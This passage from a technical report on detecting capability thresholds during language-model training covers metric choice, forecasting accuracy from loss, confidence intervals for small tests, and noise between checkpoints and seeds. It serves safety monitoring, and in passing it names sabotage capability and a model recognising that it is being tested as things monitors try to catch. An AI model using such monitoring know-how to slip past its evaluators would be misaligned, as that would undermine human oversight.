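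To check whether scoring caused the pattern, they repeated the analysis on the two exams with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score. Both became better than chance at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score started improving earlier, but only reached the level of an even guess. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 by spreading its probability evenly, without learning anything about the subject. Likewise, an improvement in the smooth LaMDA curves counts as progress on the task only once the score is better than that of an even guess.

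Du and colleagues also compared MMLU with RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format. RACE scores improved from the start, so failure to understand the format probably doesn't fully explain the models' slow early progress on MMLU. The researchers suspect MMLU's harder questions were the reason.

However, they found that scores climb gradually after the tipping point rather than jumping. They also tried continuous metrics only on the multiple-choice exams. The math problems, where a model has to write out the answer and the p^L argument applies most directly, have only exact-match scores. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a continuous metric will always move first, because on the multiple-choice exams it stayed at the guessing level for about as long as accuracy did.

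Other evidence shows sharper changes within single runs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that metric choice explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. One of their examples is a score for how much a model benefits from earlier text when it predicts the next token. The score is the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th. It has no cutoff and doesn't require several correct tokens in a row, yet it changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the models formed induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern by looking back at its earlier occurrence. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

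Berti and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, the model memorized almost none of them, and above it, memorization rose sharply. The transition also appeared in the loss on held-out text, a continuous metric.

Some studies that report a sharp change under a continuous measure are less persuasive than others. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained one model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time, and found an abrupt change in its vocabulary that the loss curve didn't show. But one of their measures was the number of correctly spelled words. A word is correct only if every character is, so this measure is a form of exact match, applied to characters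 instead of tokens.

The main disagreement is about the premise that per-token accuracy, p, rises smoothly. Researchers have good evidence that the average loss over large amounts of text falls smoothly with scale, but the derivation depends on p rising smoothly on the task itself. An average can change smoothly even if every component changes abruptly. Barez and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that models learn many small skills, each abruptly, at different times because some are more common in the data. The overall loss would then fall smoothly, but p could still jump on a task that relied on a few of these skills. To find out whether p rises smoothly on a task, a team has to measure it at closely spaced checkpoints.

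### Predicting accuracy from loss

Predicting when a capability will cross a threshold works badly for multiple-choice tests, even if pretraining loss is predictable and ability follows from loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined why by following individual questions from twelve benchmarks through five families of public models, including intermediate checkpoints.

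Scoring a multiple-choice question takes three steps. The model first assigns a probability to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. The tester then divides this by the total probability of the listed options to get the correct answer's share. The model gets the point if that share is the largest. At each step, the researchers measured how closely the result for each question correlated with the computing power used in training. On one science exam, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions when they used the log probability of the correct answer. This fell to about 40 percent after the division, and was lower still for accuracy.

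Predictability is lost because the score also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to the correct answer on a question with four options. It gets the point if it gives each of the others 0.2, but not if it gives one of them 0.5. Knowing the correct answer's probability therefore isn't enough to predict the score. Shifts of probability between wrong options don't cancel out over many questions, because they change the score only when one of those options is a close rival to the correct answer.

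The Brier score didn't solve this, since it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. So a continuous metric can still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest modeling the probability of every option on every question separately. They found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as models improve, which could help with forecasting them. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether the forecasts would be accurate enough.

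The relation between loss and ability can also change when the training data changes. According to Berti and colleagues, Elhady and colleagues (2025) found two models with the same perplexity (a standard transformation of the loss) but very different abilities. Even when the relation holds, a tipping point like 2.2 applies only to a particular setup, because loss values depend on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens. So if a team alters the training data to delay a capability, a tipping point from the ordinary run may not hold in the altered one.

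### Smoothness, predictability and mechanism

Much of the debate conflates three questions: whether the curve is smooth, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether something inside the model changed abruptly. The answers can differ for the same ability.

Smoothness depends on the metric and on what the researcher averages over. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But those models had different designs and training data. If each one jumped at a different size, the average would still rise gradually. For monitoring, the steepness of the curve matters relative to the spacing of the checkpoints. A rise that takes 20,000 steps looks gradual to a team that tests every 1,000 steps but sudden to one that tests every 50,000.

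For early warning, predictability matters more than smoothness. If p rises steadily and the p^L formula holds, a team that measures p can forecast the steep part of the exact-match curve while the score is still close to zero. The probability of a correct option relative to the incorrect options can be unpredictable even when it changes smoothly.

A model's internal mechanism and its score can change at different times. In grokking, a small network first memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Researchers found that in networks trained on modular arithmetic, the components that compute the general solution grew gradually while the test score stayed flat. The score jumped when those components took over from memorization. Barez and colleagues also cite controlled experiments in which many components slowly took on the same role and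 their combined effect produced a sharp transition. A jump in behavior, even under a continuous metric, therefore doesn't prove that any single part of the model changed abruptly.

Some researchers want to reserve "emergence" for changes in mechanism. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) argues that metrics alone can't settle whether a new capability has emerged, and that settling it requires looking at what the network has learned internally. Lubana and colleagues call a change emergent only if performance improves nonlinearly on several tasks at once and there is evidence that the model has just learned a structure the tasks share. They trained small models on an artificial language and found that performance on narrower tasks began to improve suddenly once a model had learned the language's grammar and its rules about which words can go together.

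These are reasonable definitions for a science of learning, but a safety threshold can't depend on whether they are met. A model that can carry out a sabotage plan is equally dangerous whether it learned to do so through one abrupt internal change or many small ones. For monitoring, the mechanism matters mainly if it produces a detectable sign before the behavior changes.

### Choosing metrics for a monitor

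The threshold should usually apply to completed tasks, because harm often depends on them. An attack that needs ten steps fails if the model gets only nine right. But a completed-task score can stay near zero through much of the learning, so a monitor also needs a continuous metric that can move earlier, as the probability-based score did in Billa's small models.

A score near zero isn't always reassuring. If an attacker can try repeatedly and recognize a success, a model that succeeds 0.6 percent of the time will succeed at least once in 500 independent attempts about 95 percent of the time. That model would probably score zero on a 100-question test. Where retries are easy, the team should test enough questions and attempts to measure success rates well below 1 percent, or set the threshold on the chance of at least one success in a realistic number of attempts.

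The two metrics are useful together only if the team knows how they relate. The p^L formula is a poor substitute for measuring that relationship, because it assumes independent errors and equally hard questions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with a per-token accuracy of 1.0, and the other half are hard, with 0.70. The average is 0.85, and the formula converts this to an exact-match score of 20 percent for ten-token answers. The actual score is 51 percent. If the threshold is 50 percent, a team using the formula would expect to reach it at a per-token accuracy of 0.93 and would raise the alarm late.

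The formula can also overestimate success. On long tasks without a single correct text, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, the continuous metric may be the share of steps completed. If a model always completes the first nine steps of a ten-step task but never the last, its step score is 90 percent. The formula then predicts that it will finish 35 percent of its attempts, but it finishes none.

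A team can instead record both metrics at every checkpoint of earlier runs, fit the relation between them, and commit to it in writing before the next run starts. It should then test the relation on checkpoints left out of the fit, especially ones near the threshold. For multiple-choice tests, it should save the probability of every option on every question, since the average probability of the correct answer isn't enough to reconstruct the score. It should also know the score that guessing would get on each metric, so that it doesn't mistake a model that has learned to spread its probability evenly across the options for one that has started to learn the subject.

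The team should retest the relation whenever the training data, the prompt or the stage of training changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating the prompting method as part of what one measures, and comparing results with and without worked examples. If the relation fails the test, the team can still use the continuous metric to decide when to test more checkpoints and add more questions, but shouldn't use it to estimate how far the model is from the threshold.

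## Putting an error bar on one checkpoint

A team can express the random error in a checkpoint's score as a confidence interval, the range of true scores compatible with the result, which is often drawn as an error bar. The usual formula works well for a test with several hundred questions and a score near 50 percent, but badly for small tests and for scores near 0 or 100 percent. Teams monitoring training often face both problems, because expert-written tests tend to be small and early checkpoints tend to fail them.

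### The standard error of a score

Suppose testers draw n questions at random from a large pool, and the checkpoint makes one attempt at each. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the true score is θ, each result is 1 with probability θ, and its average squared distance from θ (its variance) is

θ(1 − θ)² + (1 − θ)θ² = θ(1 − θ)

The variances of independent results add up, so the average of n results has variance θ(1 − θ)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the true one. Testers don't know θ, so they substitute the observed score p̂:

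SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

By the central limit theorem, the observed score on a large test is approximately normally distributed around the true score and falls within 1.96 standard errors (SE) of it 95 percent of the time. The normal interval is therefore p̂ ± 1.96 × SE, where p̂ is the observed score. For 50 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is 5 points, so the interval is about 40 to 60 percent. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes 384 questions, and ±2 points takes about 2,400.

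The 95 percent describes the method, meaning that if testers repeated the whole procedure many times, 95 percent of their intervals should contain the true score. The coverage is the percentage that actually do. The 95 percent applies to a single test of a single checkpoint, so a team that checks a long series of checkpoints for a threshold crossing needs wider intervals.

### Where the normal interval fails

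If a checkpoint answers none of 30 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies certainty that the model can never succeed. If it answers one correctly, the interval runs from −3 to 10 percent.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to measure how often normal intervals miss the true score. They drew 100 true scores uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true score 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. For the same spread of true scores, a direct calculation gives about 87 percent with 30 questions, 77 percent with 10 and 50 percent with 3. In a three-question test, half of the results are all right or all wrong,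 and those intervals have no width.

Bootstrapping, a popular alternative, also fell short. It redraws questions from the test at random thousands of times and measures how much the score varies. If every answer was wrong, every redrawn test scores zero, so the method shows no uncertainty at all.

These figures are averages over all possible true scores, and the problem is mostly near 0 and 100 percent. With 100 questions and a true score of 50 percent, the normal interval has about 94 percent coverage. With a true score of 2 percent, coverage falls to 87 percent, and nearly all the misses are tests with no successes. The normal interval is therefore safe for a team with a threshold of 50 percent and a few hundred questions, but not for a team with an alert threshold of a few percent.

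### Better intervals for small tests

The Wilson interval contains every θ that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error comes from θ itself instead of from p̂. Solving for θ, with z = 1.96, gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. If the checkpoint had s successes, the lower end is the θ at which s or more successes would have a probability of 2.5 percent. The upper end is the θ at which s or fewer would have that probability. Writing B(q; a, b) for the point below which a fraction q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, the ends are

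B(0.025; s, n − s + 1) and B(0.975; s + 1, n − s)

The third method is Bayesian. It treats all true scores as equally likely before the test. After s successes in n questions, the probability distribution for the true score is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), and the interval covers its middle 95 percent:

B(0.025; s + 1, n − s + 1) to B(0.975; s + 1, n − s + 1)

For 9 correct answers out of 30, the intervals are:

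| Method | Lower end (%) | Upper end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.6 | 46.4 |
| Wilson | 16.7 | 47.9 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 14.7 | 49.4 |
| Beta posterior | 16.7 | 48.0 |

The differences are small, but they matter if the threshold is 47 percent. The normal interval lies entirely below the threshold, while the other three include it.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Beta interval, both of which came close to the intended coverage even on small tests. The exact interval guarantees at least 95 percent coverage but is usually wider than necessary. Their main simulation favored the Beta interval because they drew the true scores from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they drew the scores from narrower distributions, the Beta intervals were too wide on small tests, but less so as the number of questions grew.

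### After zero successes

The most common result for a rare capability is no success at all. The question is then how high the true score could still be. If it is θ, the chance of failing all n questions is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a one-sided 95 percent upper bound:

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 0 successes in 50 questions, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on a checkpoint's success rate is 5.8 percent. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of questions, gives 6 percent. To get the bound below 1 percent, a checkpoint has to fail 299 questions in a row.

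The exact method is the better choice here. After 0 correct answers out of 50, the one-sided 95 percent Wilson bound is 5.1 percent, but a checkpoint with that true score would fail all 50 questions about 7 percent of the time, more than the 5 percent the bound should allow. The Wilson bound is therefore slightly too low, which overstates the evidence when a team wants to show that a capability is absent.

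### Prediction noise and question noise

A language model's score varies for two reasons. The program that runs the model picks each word partly at random, so the model can give different answers to the same question. This variation is called prediction noise. Question noise comes from the choice of test questions, since other questions of the same kind could produce a different score.

Let x be the chance that the model answers a particular question correctly. It is high for easy questions and low for hard ones. By the law of total variance, the variance of a single result is

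Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]

where E means the average over questions. The first term is the question noise and the second is the prediction noise. Imagine one model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, and another with an even chance on every question. Both have a true score of 50 percent, and both have a standard error of 5 points on 100 questions. But the first model has only question noise, so it will get the same score every time it takes the same test. The second has only prediction noise, so its score will change with each run.

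If the model makes K attempts at each question and the testers average the results, only the prediction noise shrinks:

variance of the score = (Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K) / n

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case where x, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question noise is then 1/12 and the prediction noise 1/6. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. On a 100-question test, four attempts per question narrow the 95 percent interval from ±9.8 points to ±6.9, and more attempts cannot narrow it below ±5.7.

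Real models seem to have more question noise than that. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution fits a model's chances of success on individual questions well, where p is the model's overall score. Under this distribution, a model that scores 50 percent has a chance near 0 on many questions and near 1 on many others. The distribution also implies that question noise and prediction noise are equal for a single score, so even unlimited attempts at each question would only narrow the interval from ±9.8 to ±6.9.

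When two models are compared on the same questions, however, much of the question noise cancels. Across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that this usually leaves prediction noise larger than question noise at ordinary temperatures, between 0.7 and 1. (Temperature controls how random the choice of words is.) On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer programs, prediction noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

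Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor way to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and x is again spread evenly. At temperature zero the model always gives its most likely answer, so every x above one half becomes 1 and every x below it becomes 0. The prediction noise disappears, but the question noise triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays the same. If x ranges from 1/3 to 1, setting the temperature to zero also raises the true score from 67 to 75 percent.

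On multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, testers can remove prediction noise without this side effect by recording the probability the model assigns to the correct answer instead of sampling an answer. This works when the threshold applies to the average of those probabilities. If the threshold applies to the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct, as it does in the invented run, testers have to accept the larger question noise.

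### A test with 30 problems

Developers often test reasoning models on AIME, a high-school math competition with 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on the 2024 problems 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is probably a range, not a standard deviation, because scores on 30 fixed questions answered independently can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their larger results table, which uses ten runs per model, no standard deviation on these problems exceeds 8.9 points.

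That is still a lot of noise, and several published improvements from reinforcement learning were too small to distinguish from it. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

Averaging ten runs reduces the prediction noise but not the question noise. DeepSeek's small model R1-Distill 1.5B averaged 28.7 percent on the 2024 problems, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The formula for a proportion gives a full standard error of 8.3 points for one run, and subtracting the variances leaves about 6.7 points of question noise. Averaging ten runs cuts the prediction noise to 1.5 points, but the combined standard error is still 6.9. The 95 percent interval for the model's accuracy on problems of this kind is therefore roughly 15 to 42 percent. The same model averaged 22.3 percent on the 2025 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe those as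 harder, but question noise alone could explain a gap of that size.

They also found differences that more runs would not remove. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its average AIME score by up to 8 points. The hardware and software, like the elicitation, therefore have to stay the same across checkpoints.

### Repeated attempts and related questions

Attempts at the same question tend to agree, so each one adds less information than an attempt at a new question. A common mistake is to treat ten attempts at each of 30 questions as 300 independent results. For R1-Distill, this would give a standard error of 2.6 points instead of 6.9.

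The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance. With m attempts per question, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same question. This correlation equals the question noise divided by the total noise. For R1-Distill, ρ is about 0.66 and the design effect about 7, so the 300 attempts are worth only 43 independent ones. Unlimited attempts would be worth n/ρ, or about 45. If the team can get more questions, it should spend its computing budget on them and not on more attempts.

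Questions can also be related to each other, as when several refer to one passage of text or when testers make ten versions of one scenario. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which group the related results. With N results in total and an average score s̄, the formula is

SE = (1/N) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

where s_ic is result i in cluster c. It adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If the results in a cluster all err in the same direction, their sum is large. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The test was therefore only about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems in ten languages, the standard error almost doubled.

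The formula is reliable only with many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered normal intervals also had poor coverage on small tests. Only a Bayesian method worked at every size they simulated. It gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate.

No formula can estimate ρ, the correlation between attempts at the same question, from a test with no successes. When a model fails all ten attempts at each of five questions, the upper bound on its success rate is 5.8 percent only if the 50 attempts are independent. If attempts at the same question always agree, the team has five results instead of 50, and the bound is 45 percent.

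### Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions

Suppose one checkpoint answers 45 of 100 questions correctly and a later one answers 55. The separate normal intervals, 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, overlap substantially. If the two checkpoints had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 7.0 points

and the improvement would be 10 ± 14 points, which is compatible with no improvement at all.

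If both checkpoints answered the same questions, the team can compare them question by question. Suppose both were right on 42 questions and both wrong on 42, only the earlier checkpoint was right on 3, and only the later one was right on 13. Subtracting the earlier result from the later one on each question gives 0 for 84 questions, −1 for 3 and +1 for 13. These differences have a variance of 0.16 − 0.10² = 0.15, so the standard error of their mean is √(0.15/100), or 3.9 points. The improvement is now 10 ± 7.6 points, with 95 percent confidence. A sign test, which uses only the 16 questions where the results differed, gives a similar answer. If the checkpoints were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would happen about 2 percent of the time.

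The paired comparison is more precise because questions that are hard for one checkpoint are usually hard for the other. An unusually difficult set of questions lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. In symbols,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is positive when the two agree about which questions are hard.

Wang found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error between two models is about the same as the standard error of one score. In the example, that would be 5 points instead of 7, a smaller reduction than the invented numbers suggest. Pairing helps more when the models are similar or when scores are averaged over repeated answers. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50 percent have to differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points,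 and the two together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software problems. With one answer per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. This averaging is a good way to tell which run is better, but it makes it harder to tell when a capability appeared. Repeated attempts at each problem from a single checkpoint avoid this problem.

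Pairing can show that a checkpoint has improved, but not that it has passed a threshold, because the threshold is a fixed number and there is no second score to cancel the question noise. If the 100 questions happen to be easier than the pool they came from, every checkpoint in the run will score too high. Question noise therefore acts much like a systematic error within one run. Testing more checkpoints on the same questions doesn't reduce it, but comparing two runs on those questions largely cancels it.

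### Success in any of k attempts

Where an attacker can retry, testers often count a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability x, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − x)ᵏ

With k = 50, per-attempt success rates of 1, 2 and 5 percent give any-of-50 scores of 39, 64 and 92 percent. The any-of-50 score reaches 50 percent when the per-attempt rate is only 1.4 percent, so a model can cross a 50 percent threshold much earlier in training under this rule than when scored on single attempts. Near that point, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the per-attempt rate changes the any-of-50 score by about 2.5 points.

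A short run of failures proves little. By the same formula, after 50 failures at equally hard tasks, the upper bound on the per-attempt success rate is 5.8 percent. A model with that rate would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success in the next 50 attempts.

Testers can't convert an average per-attempt rate into an any-of-k score unless they know how the successes are distributed. A model with a 2 percent chance on every question has an any-of-50 score of 64 percent. A model that always solves 2 percent of the questions and never solves the others also has an average of 2 percent, but its any-of-50 score is 2 percent too. The team should therefore save the results for each question. If it makes m attempts at a question, with m at least k, and c of them succeed, an unbiased estimate of the any-of-k score for that question is

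1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The error bar then comes from the variation between questions, because more attempts don't create more questions.

Any-of-k scoring can also hide a real change. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared R1-Distill with DeepScaleR, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME problems, DeepScaleR led by 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with any of five and 0.2 with any of ten. With only 30 problems, these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that the extra training mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. That improvement would matter to a team whose threat model allows one attempt, but might not if the team assumes many.

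The rule is unsuitable for tests that a model can pass by luck. On questions with four options, guessing gives an any-of-ten score of 94 percent. Grading errors accumulate in the same way, so an automatic grader that wrongly accepts 1 percent of failed attempts would give a model with no ability an any-of-50 score of 39 percent.

### Which questions the interval is about

All of these intervals, except those that count only prediction noise, assume that the testers drew their questions at random from a larger population, which Miller calls hypothetical, infinite and unseen. In practice, a few experts usually write the questions by hand rather than sampling them.

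*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Prediction noise affects both, but question noise affects only generalized accuracy. Suppose a checkpoint's most likely answers are correct on 15 of 30 questions. Its benchmark accuracy is 50 percent, with no error bar, while the Wilson interval for its generalized accuracy runs from 33 to 67 percent. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

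If a framework defines its threshold as a score on a particular test, benchmark accuracy is enough to decide whether a checkpoint has crossed it. Wang gives a similar example of a driving test with published questions, where the examiners want to know whether the candidate has learned those questions. But developers set the threshold because they worry about what a model can do outside the test, so they need generalized accuracy.

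For hand-written questions, the most defensible population is the questions that the same writers would have produced by the same process. An interval for that population accounts for the luck of which ideas occurred to them, but not for their shared blind spots. If they all think of situational awareness as knowing facts about language models, adding more questions will narrow the interval without showing whether the model can recognize a test. Discarding every question that an existing model can answer also changes the population to questions that this model tends to get wrong, so its score will be lower than on the unfiltered questions.

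A team can make the population more concrete by listing the kinds of situations the test should cover, writing many more questions than it needs, and drawing the test from them at random. The interval then applies to that pool. The team can also have several groups write questions independently and treat each group's questions as a cluster. With only three or four groups, the interval will be wide and hard to estimate, but large differences between the model's scores on each group's questions would show that the result depends heavily on who wrote the test.

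## Separating variation between checkpoints from variation between training runs

A team checking whether the current run has crossed the threshold is asking about one model, so it can ignore what other training seeds would have produced. But if it wants to know when the same recipe will cross next time, or whether a change to the recipe delayed the crossing, it needs the distribution of onsets over many possible runs, and the current run is a single draw from that distribution.

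To keep the sources of variation apart, we can write the observed score of run r at step t as a sum:

s_r(t) = m(t) + a_r(t) + b_r(t) + e_r(t)

Here m(t) is the average true score over all seeds, and a_r(t) is the seed variation, the lasting difference between this run and that average. The checkpoint noise, b_r(t), is the brief movement of the true score around the run's own trend, and e_r(t) is the error of the test. The first three terms add up to the checkpoint's true score, so only e_r(t) is error for a team monitoring this run. A team predicting the next run needs m(t) and the spread of a_r(t), and it can't learn that spread from one run, however well it tests each checkpoint.

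When scores vary from one checkpoint to the next, a brief rise above the threshold matters if somebody might run that checkpoint, but it counts as error under a persistence rule, which requires scores to stay above the threshold over several checkpoints.

### How much of the variation comes from the test

Comparisons between runs include measurement error, which makes the runs look more different than they are. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) labeled problems by difficulty, using 32 sampled answers per problem, and checked whether models from different training seeds gave the same labels. The overlap between the labeled sets was 0.751, where 1 is perfect agreement. Evaluating one fixed checkpoint twice gave an overlap of only 0.798. About 81 percent of the apparent disagreement between seeds (0.202 out of 0.249) could therefore arise without any difference in training.

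Repeating the evaluation reveals prediction noise, but a fixed set of questions can also exaggerate the differences between runs. Suppose all runs of a recipe are equally good, with a true score of 50 percent, but each learns a different random half of the material. Their scores on a fixed test of 100 questions will still have a standard deviation of 5 points. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) proved that, on average, the variance between runs on a finite test overestimates the variance in their true error. For image classifiers trained to convergence, he estimated that the variance in true error was 20 times smaller than the variance on the test, which makes the standard deviation about 4.5 times smaller.

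That result doesn't carry over to every language test. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared six tests. The largest, with about 33,000 machine-written questions, had the most checkpoint noise, more than a sample of 300 questions from an easy science exam. With 33,000 independent questions, the standard error is at most 0.3 points, so most of the variation between checkpoints was probably a real change in how the model answered questions of this kind, which adding questions wouldn't have removed.

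### How much pretraining runs differ

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, changing only the seed for the initial parameters. They trained each model on 210 billion tokens and saved 21 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint, they computed the standard deviation of the ten models' scores, then averaged these standard deviations across checkpoints. Some of their results are below, with the standard error of a single score for comparison.

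| Test | Questions | Mean final score (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Standard error of one score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
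| MMLU, completing the text | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that seed variation is generally well below the 95 percent confidence interval. But they compare one standard deviation across seeds with 1.96 standard errors. A fairer comparison is with one standard error, which seed variation exceeds in 5 of their 14 rows. If seeds affected each question independently, this could happen only by chance, so the runs must have gained or lost on many questions together on those tests. On MMLU, where the models were still guessing, a tendency such as favoring one answer letter could have that effect.

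They also trained a single model with 13 billion parameters for longer. Its score on the letter version of MMLU jumped at about 800 billion tokens, under both accuracy and a continuous metric. With only one run, nobody can tell whether the score would have jumped at the same point with another seed.

Fixing the order of the training data may not reduce the variation much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the standard deviation of the loss over five small models was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two effects were independent, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but the figures suggest that changing either one alone produces most of the variation. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight models with 1.3 billion parameters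 varied greatly on some tests even when they saw the data in the same order.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public collection of repeated runs, with fifty runs covering ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 154 checkpoints per run. Both the initial parameters and the data order differ between seeds. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but the runs often disagreed on individual questions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, settled at about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 25 percent, two such runs give the same answer on only about 63 percent of questions. The point in training at which one run learns to answer a particular question is therefore a poor guide to when another run will learn it, even when their overall scores match.

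Two of the ten largest models were outliers whose training loss spiked and whose accuracy dropped suddenly. A team that had trained only one of the ten would either have had a misleading picture of the recipe, from an outlier, or not have known that such failures happen.

Van der Wal and colleagues also used statistics of the parameters to sort the checkpoints into five states, and recorded when each run moved from one state to another. For the four smaller sizes, the standard deviation of each transition's timing was at most 3,500 steps out of 143,000. For the largest size, it was more than 20,000 steps for three of the four transitions, even without the two outliers. The spread in timing can therefore differ greatly between model sizes, at least for these transitions, which aren't capabilities. Billa measured capability onsets directly in small models, with three seeds per size. On hard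 tasks, the onsets typically differed by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds.

In fine-tuning, the seed can affect scores more than the choice of questions does. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated a fine-tuning recipe and changed only the seed. Variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error, which was ±3.4 points on their 1,000-question test. So the finding from 7-billion-parameter pretraining that seeds usually matter less than the choice of questions isn't a general rule.

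### How much a score moves within one run

Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. In every task category except translation, eight of the nine, scores kept rising and falling between checkpoints throughout training. Answers to many individual questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong, long after early training. In the last fifth of training, the average change from one checkpoint to the next did not consistently shrink with model size, so a team can't assume that a larger model will have a steadier curve.

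Heineman and colleagues define several measures of variation between checkpoints and between training runs. In these measures, U(t) is the score at checkpoint t, T is the number of checkpoints, and σ is a standard deviation.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Seed noise | σ, over runs with different initial parameters, of each run's average score on its last n checkpoints |
| Data-order noise | the same, over runs with different data orders |
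| Total variation | (1/T) Σ \|U(t) − U(t−1)\| − (1/T)(U(T) − U(0)) |
| Checkpoint noise | σ of the last n scores in one run |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | (largest difference between any two models ÷ their mean score) ÷ (checkpoint noise ÷ that run's mean score) |

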